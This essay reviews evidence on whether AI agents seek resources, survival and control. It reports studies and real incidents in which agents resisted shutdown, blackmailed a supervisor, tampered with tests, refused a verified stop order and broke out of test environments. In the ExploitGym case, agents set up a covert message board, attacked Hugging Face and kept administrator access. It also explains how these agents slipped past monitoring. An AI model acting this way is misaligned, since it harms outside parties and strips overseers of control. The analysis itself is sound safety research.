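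The high figures mostly show models following the prompt, which recommended the behaviour that the judge was looking for. The low figures show that a sentence or two can suppress nearly all of that behaviour, at least in what a model writes. Each model answered each prompt once, and Hoscilowicz reports no results for prompts without an added ending, so the study doesn't establish what these models would say if the prompt neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour.

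Alparslan and colleagues studied the effect of training by running the same scenarios on 16 successive versions of OLMo-3, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. In the last stage, the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics and coding. If training by reward generally taught models to value resources and survival, the rate should have risen throughout.

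| Stage of training | Answers labelled convergent, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 19 |
| After preference training | 29 |
| Reward training, step 200 | 35 |
| Reward training, final version | 9 |

The rate rose early in reward training and then fell to less than half its starting level. A larger model in the same family started at 36% and ended at 22%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct answers gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or protect itself. The peak is less certain than the fall, because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at step 200, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but on 88% for the final version. These results concern what models write about imaginary situations, so they are weak evidence about self-maintenance, expansion or control.

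### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out died. In most experiments, the agents were given no goal, only a list of possible actions. These included sharing energy with other agents and the option to "attack and kill other agents" to take their energy.

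In the harshest experiment, two agents with 20 units of energy each started side by side on a grid with no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition. The paper's abstract reports attack rates above 80% for "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, and the newer GPT-4.1 never attacked.

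Killing another agent for its energy is both expansion and control, but under the experiment's rules an attack used no energy. Moving used two units and standing still used one, and an agent could attack while doing either. An agent with 20 units could take up to 20 more and roughly double the time it had left. Any agent that preferred to stay alive and had no objection to killing would do this, so the experiment mainly shows which models objected to killing.

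The prompt also asked agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings", which encourages a model to play a starving character. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. They suggest that its earlier aggression may therefore have reflected genuine survival instincts. The fall is equally consistent with a model that continues a survival story differently from a game. With six trials per condition, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which prompt stopped the attacks.

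In another experiment, the researchers told agents to collect treasure. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison that the prompt warned would soon kill them, four models complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. An agent that wanted only the treasure would have crossed the poison if it had any chance of succeeding, because survival without the treasure would be worth nothing to it. The agents that held back seem to have treated survival as a final goal, or to have imitated people who do. That could be a safety problem, but it isn't an example of instrumental convergence.

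The experiments that put less pressure on survival are more relevant to how much an agent accumulates. When food was plentiful and reproducing required 150 units of energy, most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced soon after they had that much, while a minority built up larger reserves first. In a separate experiment with a population limit, GPT-4o agents kept exploring once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, but GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving, which is consistent with seeking only a limited amount of energy.

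### Resisting shutdown

The most discussed shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, they learned that the next request would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, which kept them running but gained them no new resources.

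Clearer instructions reduced the resistance. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

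A Google DeepMind team then examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance stopped when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad reports that resistance also stopped in three leading models when the team explained how to shut down, and when it said that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after being told it would be wiped.

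These findings count against a survival instinct, but not entirely against instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee robot also resists shutdown only to finish its task. But a sentence of clarification stopped the models from resisting, whereas the robot, whose only goal is its task, would ignore it. The models behaved more like assistants who were trying to do what the user wanted and had misjudged it.

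Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models, and that nothing in the experiment was harmful. His point about Grok 4 holds for the clarified prompts, but users rarely say whether being able to stop an agent matters more than finishing the task. The original prompt, under which three models nearly always resisted being stopped, may therefore be closer to ordinary use.

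In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude tried to control the supervisor by threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models in such crises. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), points out that harmful action was the only way for a model to protect its goal in this scenario, so the models may have been treating it as a puzzle to solve. Some also reasoned about what was good for the company, not for themselves. The review notes that neither of the two self-preservation studies it discusses tests whether a model gathers resources as a precaution, such as by buying a battery.

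### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their test to avoid most of these problems. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on seven routine tasks in a simulated workplace. Each task had an official route that agents could find in the documentation, and a shortcut that the prompt didn't mention. Afterwards, a program checked the state of the computer for evidence that the agent had used the shortcut, which left little room for a judge's opinion. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs.

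| Task | Official route | Shortcut | Level of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a shortage of cloud credits | Use fewer services, request more time | Take another team's credits | Expansion and control |
| Run a job on graphics processors before a deadline | Request a larger quota | Use an account with more privileges | Expansion |
| Carry work over to the next shift | Use the approved handover queue | Keep hidden notes for later sessions | Expansion |
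| Get a financial audit to pass | Correct the records | Move funds into a restricted reserve | Control |
| Update software near a maintenance period | Pause when maintenance starts | Override the maintenance controls | Control |
| Save a training run that is about to end | Save a copy, request more time | Disable the cost or shutdown controls | Control |
| Submit work before a machine shuts down | Submit it, request more time | Interfere with the shutdown | Control |

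Requesting more time or a larger quota is a proper way to keep working, like renewing a lease on a server. The official routes therefore allow self-maintenance and some expansion, and the test measures whether agents go further. Agents did go further in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Of these, 73 came from the tasks involving cloud credits, the software update and the machine about to shut down. The other 13 came from 960 runs of the remaining four tasks, including the one in which an agent could get more processor time from a privileged account.

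Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took a shortcut in about 17% of runs and together accounted for two-thirds of all cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. The eight models from other developers took one in 2.2% of runs on average.

The eight conditions help to explain why agents took the shortcuts. The published rates and differences imply these counts:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
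|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Rules vague, official route open | 14 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 |

When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. When the official route couldn't complete the task, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, or 18%. We would expect this increase from the outage example, since these agents had no good alternative. In the other 173 blocked runs, they usually left the task unfinished. In one blocked task, the cloud budget was still 500 credits short after the agent had tried everything the rules allowed. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and stopped, while GLM-5.1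 transferred another team's credits and said that the finance department could sort it out later.

The last two rows give the most informative comparison for the convergence claim. The rules allowed the shortcut in both, but agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. So its usefulness mattered, as the argument predicts. That agents took it only once when it didn't help also counts against a stronger version of the argument, in which an agent regards credits and processor time as valuable for almost any purpose and so would have a reason to take some even when the present task didn't need them. But these tasks were short, and an agent that expected no later work had no reason to save resources.

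A follow-up review of what agents wrote in these runs, done largely by AI models, confirmed a deliberate shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 78 of the 83, the agent connected the shortcut to its assigned task, and in 74 it tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's interests. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, agents took a shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. That fell to 4 of 18 when agents were reminded of the policy, and also to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck.

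### Administering a computer under threat

In the *SysAdmin* tests, agents had wide access to a Linux machine and were supposed to use only the permissions each job needed. Each run was a single conversation with ten jobs, such as repairing a service or adding a user. Azarm and colleagues varied whether the prompt included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether it included a warning that someone would check for shortcuts. They ran each of seven models ten times per condition, collecting 2,800 completed jobs.

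An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of these, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues estimate a power-seeking rate of 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and no more than 1.5% for any other model. Part of Gemini's rate reflects confusion, since the model often started jobs that nobody had assigned yet. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had explicitly told an agent to seek more power, so it could recognise blatant cases, but it may have missed subtler ones.

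Scores for different kinds of behaviour follow the three levels fairly closely. On average, judges flagged unauthorised changes to the machine, a form of control, in 2.4% of jobs, resource acquisition in 0.9% and self-preservation in 0.3%. Resource acquisition included collecting unnecessary data as well as hoarding computing power. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of resource acquisition, at 3.7%, but an overall power-seeking score of only 0.8%, so the scores evidently depend on how the judge approaches the question.

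The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 1% of jobs with the threat alone, 2% with neither the threat nor the warning, and 2.1% with both. When threatened, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to jobs it had failed and tried to fix them, saying openly that it wanted to get above 70%. Azarm and colleagues count this as self-preservation, but it is a mild form, like an employee redoing poor work to avoid being fired.

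Other results are more worrying for control. When Azarm and colleagues sent agents a security alert telling them to abandon their work, with the correct verification code, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it 60% to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40% of the time. The models' stated reasons were that the alert was fake or lacked proper authority, and in Claude's case the researchers couldn't send it through the more trusted system channel. The researchers don't count these refusals as power-seeking. That is reasonable if the term implies a motive, but an operator who can't stop an agent has lost control of it, whatever the agent's reason.

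GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also cheated on their tests in more than 8% of jobs, for instance by tampering with the tests. Both models cheated more often than they acquired resources. An agent whose goal is to pass a test needs extra resources only if they are the easiest way to pass it.

Other recent work also suggests caution about inferring motives from models' behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examined how far models' unsanctioned behaviour is strategic, meaning that it responds to what would matter to an agent with a plan. The study varied 12 features of the situation and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 settings. Strategic features predicted the behaviour about as well as non-strategic ones did. Hopman and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, including resource acquisition and self-preservation. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, that study found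 low rates of scheming in realistic situations, but the rates were very sensitive to prompt phrases that encouraged agents to act independently.

### Recognising a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, especially if it is scheming. Detection could also raise the rate of misbehaviour, because the model may treat the scenario as harmless fiction and act out the dramatic option.

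Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that the agents suspected a test and found 11 clear cases among 1,680 runs. In ten of them, the agent took no shortcut. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that researchers were probing its safety and took the shortcut anyway. So few cases can't explain the low overall rate of shortcuts, but the search could only find suspicions that the agents put into words. Azarm and colleagues' check for awareness has the same limitation, because it also relied on the agents' stated reasoning.

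Making a test more realistic reduces the problem but tends to lower the stakes. Except in some evaluations where agents reached real outside systems, the agents worked in closed environments where nobody lost anything. Most tests also last only minutes or hours, while the argument for expansion is strongest for patient agents with long projects. A low rate in a short task therefore doesn't rule out a much higher rate in a task that lasts a year.

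### A test that would isolate expansion

None of these studies requires the agent to give up a realistic amount in exchange for more resources. In the outage example, the price was the reason not to buy a second battery. An agent that takes extra credits without giving anything up may value them a lot or hardly at all, so researchers can learn how much it wants them only by making it give something up.

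A better experiment could use the problem-solving agent itself. Suppose it has one processor and a day to work on problems, and it can attach more processors from a shared pool. The basic prompt describes the problems but doesn't mention processors. The agent can learn about them from the system's documentation. The researchers then change one thing at a time.

| What the researchers vary | What the comparison would show |
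|---|---|
| Extra processors speed up the work, or make no difference | Whether the agent takes them because they are useful |
| The prompt says nothing about resources, or says to use only one processor | Whether the agent is guessing what the user wants |
| The agent must solve 20 problems, or as many as it can | Whether an open-ended goal leads to more expansion |
| The problems are proofs, molecules or advertisements | Whether agents with different goals behave alike |
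| Processors are free, or each takes an hour to set up | How much the agent will give up for them |
| The processors are idle, or another team is using them | Whether expansion turns into control |

The first two rows separate expansion from instruction-following. Suppose agents take extra processors in 30% of runs when doing so speeds up the work and in 28% when it makes no difference. Usefulness would then explain only 2 of the 30 percentage points, and the rest might be habit or curiosity. If the rates were 30% and 1%, usefulness would explain nearly all of the expansion. But an agent told to solve as many problems as it can might reasonably assume that the user wants it to use every available processor. If it stops taking processors when the prompt says to use only one, it was probably trying to serve the user, like the models in Google DeepMind's version of the shutdown test. If it keeps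 taking them, its reason for expanding doesn't depend on permission.

The researchers should also record how many processors the agent takes, not just whether it takes any. If the agent has a list of 20 problems, it would be sensible for it to attach two processors and stop when it has finished. If it kept attaching processors after solving the twentieth problem, that would be the first good laboratory example of what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.

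The comparison of useful and useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* is the nearest existing equivalent, but all its tasks could be finished, and it recorded only whether an agent broke a rule. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to measure. Researchers would need nearly 600 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate from a 2% rate. That is almost three times as many as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had across all ten models.

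## What agents have taken in real incidents

Incidents have no control group, but unlike most laboratory tests, they include agents that worked for days instead of minutes and agents that reached outside organisations' computers. All the incidents here happened while developers or government testers were training or testing agents, not during ordinary use. For each one, we need to know what the agents took, why they seem to have taken it, and whether they kept it or used it to get more. We also need to know who established these facts, because the developer often holds the only records.

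### ROME and the mining software

ROME is a language-model agent that writes and runs software. In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that ROME had tried during training to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing long calculations in return for digital money. The story was based on *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the Alibaba-affiliated team that built ROME.

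According to the paper, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred over several training runs and coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. In the logs, the team saw that ROME had started the commands that led to the traffic. In one case it had also opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine. The team had not asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

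ROME took processor time on machines that the team had provided for something else, which is expansion on a small scale. The team interprets the behaviour as an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent by reward to use tools, but gives little evidence for this. Its account of the incident doesn't include how much ROME mined, who would have received the money, or any quotes from ROME's reasoning.

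Some press reports went further than the paper. *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (Oramas, 2026) claimed that ROME had apparently determined that more compute and money would help it complete its tasks. But mining uses up compute, so it would help an agent solve more problems only if the agent could later spend the money on its work. If each training episode ended with its task, ROME had no later work to spend it on.

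Another explanation is that ROME was just trying things. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* mentions the idea that training by reward encouraged it to explore. An agent trained this way tries many sequences of actions, and the training strengthens whatever comes before a reward, including steps that did nothing to earn it. ROME had also learned from about a million public code repositories, some of which may well have contained mining software. It could therefore have run a mining program even if it had no use for the money.

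ROME may also have run somebody else's mining program by accident. Trend Micro, a security company, has described criminal groups that take over Alibaba Cloud servers for mining. The timing counts against an ordinary break-in, since an intruder would have no reason to run the software only when ROME was running. But if ROME downloaded a software package with a hidden mining program, the traffic would start when ROME ran the package, and the logs would show ROME starting it. The team described ROME as "proactively" starting the commands, which makes this less likely, but ruling it out would require seeing the commands themselves.

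The payment address would help to decide between these explanations. If ROME created it, the idea that ROME was trying to get money would be much more plausible. If security companies had already linked the address to criminals, they had probably exploited ROME. The paper also doesn't report that any run used money or access from an earlier one, so ROME seems to have taken processor time repeatedly without accumulating anything. The incident is weak evidence that ROME was trying to get resources, though it is good evidence that a developer can lose track of what its processors are doing.

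### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

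OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But the agents shared a service for installing software, and some found they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Agents also found a way onto the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

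Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The agents in the simulated office described earlier also broke rules far more often when the official route was blocked.

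OpenAI's technical report lists what the agents took. They used logins that other people had left exposed on the internet. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained administrator-level access to a group of its computers, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also kept files in a stranger's storage account and broke into a computing environment that another company's customer had rented. Inside OpenAI, they took administrator control of the software service, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

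All of this is expansion, and much of it is also control of other people's property. But the agents don't seem to have been short of processing power. They mostly sought information, and access to machines was a way to get it.

### A score or a stock of resources

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

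Hundreds of agents went after other people's computers because of an ordinary, mistaken doubt. Each had a bounded goal and already had what it needed, but doubted that its answer would count. This resembles Bostrom's machine that keeps gathering equipment because it can't be sure it has finished, but his machine is almost certain of success, whereas these agents had a specific reason to expect failure.

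METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and used AI agents to sort their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
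| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis found that about 60 agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 after solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions, saying the agents tried to cheat by finding answers online, and Fortune (2026) describes their purpose the same way. METR points out that many of the agents were already confident their task was impossible, and if it was, there was no legitimate solution to find.

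The agents' behaviour supports the claim that resources are useful for many purposes. Agents working on different tasks built up a shared stock of credentials, tools and internet access that could help them all. In METR's paraphrase, one agent reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. Two-thirds of the sampled agents had some interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, as Omohundro would predict.

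But the agents' final goals were nearly identical, since they all wanted to pass the same test and thought the same scorer was stopping them. The incident therefore can't show that gathering credentials is a convergent goal. It would have been much better evidence if agents designing drugs or writing advertisements had also gathered credentials.

METR's finding therefore fits the narrow pursuit of a score better than a general drive to acquire resources. But a narrow goal doesn't keep an agent's methods narrow if the approved method can't work. These agents had a small goal, and their search for a way to reach it still took them through the systems of several organisations.

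Activity fell after the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer. One agent that had been directing hundreds of others seems to have lost interest after they found no link between Hugging Face and the test. We would expect this if the agents wanted access only as a means to a score. But a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from lost interest.

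Some of what the agents did was exploratory rather than calculated. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. A Hugging Face employee, quoted in Fortune, similarly said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

OpenAI traces part of this behavior to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. An agent trained this way may have learned to break out whenever it gets stuck, without judging each time whether it is worthwhile.

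Alparslan and colleagues found a different result in OLMo-3. Its written answers showed less interest in resources and survival by the end of its reward training. The two results may be compatible, because OLMo-3 earned its rewards mainly for correct answers, while OpenAI's model sometimes earned them by breaking out.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

METR found agents that risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the other agents, even though an agent that wants to pass a test has reason to keep running until it does. Some tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, knowing that they would almost certainly fail their task if the experiment went wrong. Others set up devices that would report on the scorer after the agents had stopped running and could no longer benefit.

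Part of this fits the rule from the outage example that an agent with little left to lose should accept large risks. One agent had plenty of its computing budget left but believed the scorer would reject it whatever it did. It concluded that it had almost no prospects and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Another agent thought a risky experiment could help it in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%. It removed its device minutes before submitting.

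Self-interest doesn't explain the rest. Some agents described their actions as altruistic, and others gave in to pressure from agents that recruited volunteers. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, which may be why it treated the other agents as colleagues. These agents protected the group's access more consistently than their own survival. It would have been wrong to predict that each agent would preserve itself, although the group as a whole behaved rather like Omohundro's robot.

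Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts stopped few of them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered that social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email complied. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. One justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

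This weakens Thorstad's suggestion that models trained on a large share of human knowledge are much less likely to go wrong in these ways. These agents could explain why they shouldn't attack Hugging Face, just as GPT-4o could explain why it shouldn't give people cancer. In Carlsmith's framework, their aversion to the means was too weak to outweigh a small chance of a better score.

### What the agents kept

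The agents kept some of what they took, at least inside OpenAI. In late June, before the attack, agents gained administrator control of the software service and created a lasting account there. They held this access for more than a week, until OpenAI took the service offline and replaced it. New agents set up another message board within about a day after the tests restarted.

In the clearest case of one agent building on another's gains, agents obtained a key on 13 July that let them issue themselves administrator credentials, and they left material from this work in storage. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. They then moved further into OpenAI's cloud systems. The access did not depend on any single agent continuing to run, because the agents had stored the material where others could find it.

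This comes closer than anything else in these incidents to a growing stock of resources, but its purpose is unclear. METR was not sure how the agents used the administrator credentials they had acquired by 13 July, or whether they used them at all, and its investigation didn't cover what happened afterwards. If the agents gathered access they had no immediate use for, that would be better evidence that resource acquisition is a convergent goal than the attack on Hugging Face.

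The evidence for what the agents took is fairly strong, because OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately and identified the same credentials. The explanation of why the agents took them depends more on METR, whose investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

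### Other tests that reached real targets

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* describes agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI that broke out of their test environments and acted maliciously on the open internet to achieve their objectives. By this account, Anthropic's models also acted maliciously as a means of completing a task.

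Around the same time, agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and that GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models AISI tested took none.

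In the most serious case, Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a piece of software with what AISI called sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour. The maintainer rejected its code. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI reports that the agents' attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. The agents tried to influence people and systems outside the test, but they don't seem to have gained anything they could keep.

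### Agents that pay for their own compute

A developer can also build an agent to cover its own costs by giving it a way to earn money and telling it to pay for its server. Cryptocurrency makes this easier because an agent that holds the key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it without a bank account or legal ownership. Axios notes in its report on ROME that cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy, including the ability to exchange funds.

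When such an agent pays its server bill, it is following its design, so its self-maintenance is not evidence of convergence. How it uses any surplus is more informative. Suppose it earns $50 a day and its server costs $30. After 90 days it has saved $1,800, enough to run for 60 days without income. If it then stops saving and passes the surplus to its owner, it is acting as if it has reached a savings target. If it rents a second server that its work doesn't need, and nobody told it to grow, it is expanding beyond self-maintenance.

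The share of agents that expand in a later population can overstate how common that tendency was at the start, because agents that copy themselves multiply. Suppose that, of 100 self-funding agents, 90 save their surplus and 10 spend it on making one copy of themselves each month. If every copy does the same, those 10 will have become 640 after six months, and 88% of all the agents will be ones that expand, although only 10% of the original agents had any tendency to do so. The agents that multiply would come to dominate even if hardly any agent had reasoned its way to wanting more.

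### Rates, motives and unnoticed cases

The rate in the Hugging Face incident varies widely depending on which agents we count. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which means at least 20,000.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All those launched | At least 20,000 | At most 3.5% |
| Those that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
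| Those on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The last figure suggests that an agent's behavior depends heavily on what the agents around it are doing. None of these figures measures how often an agent would behave this way in ordinary use, where it has more safeguards and usually a task it can complete. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers get, it found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 is easier to interpret because AISI counted every attempt, but 9 of the 10 came from one model.

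Motives are harder to establish than rates because the transcripts contain what the agents wrote while they worked, which may not be what caused them to act. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. An experiment could help by offering the same agents credentials that didn't affect their score and checking whether they still collected them.

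In the ROME, AISI and OpenAI incidents, security systems raised the alarm because of unusual traffic or unusual use of accounts. An agent that used spare processors on a network where it was allowed to be might not have triggered them. Even when an alarm goes off, people may not understand what it means. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged their activity, and the staff on duty traced it to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in until 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced it.

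The best evidence for the convergence argument would be an agent that took a little extra compute, did nothing noticeable with it, and kept it for later, but these alarms are least likely to detect that kind of theft.
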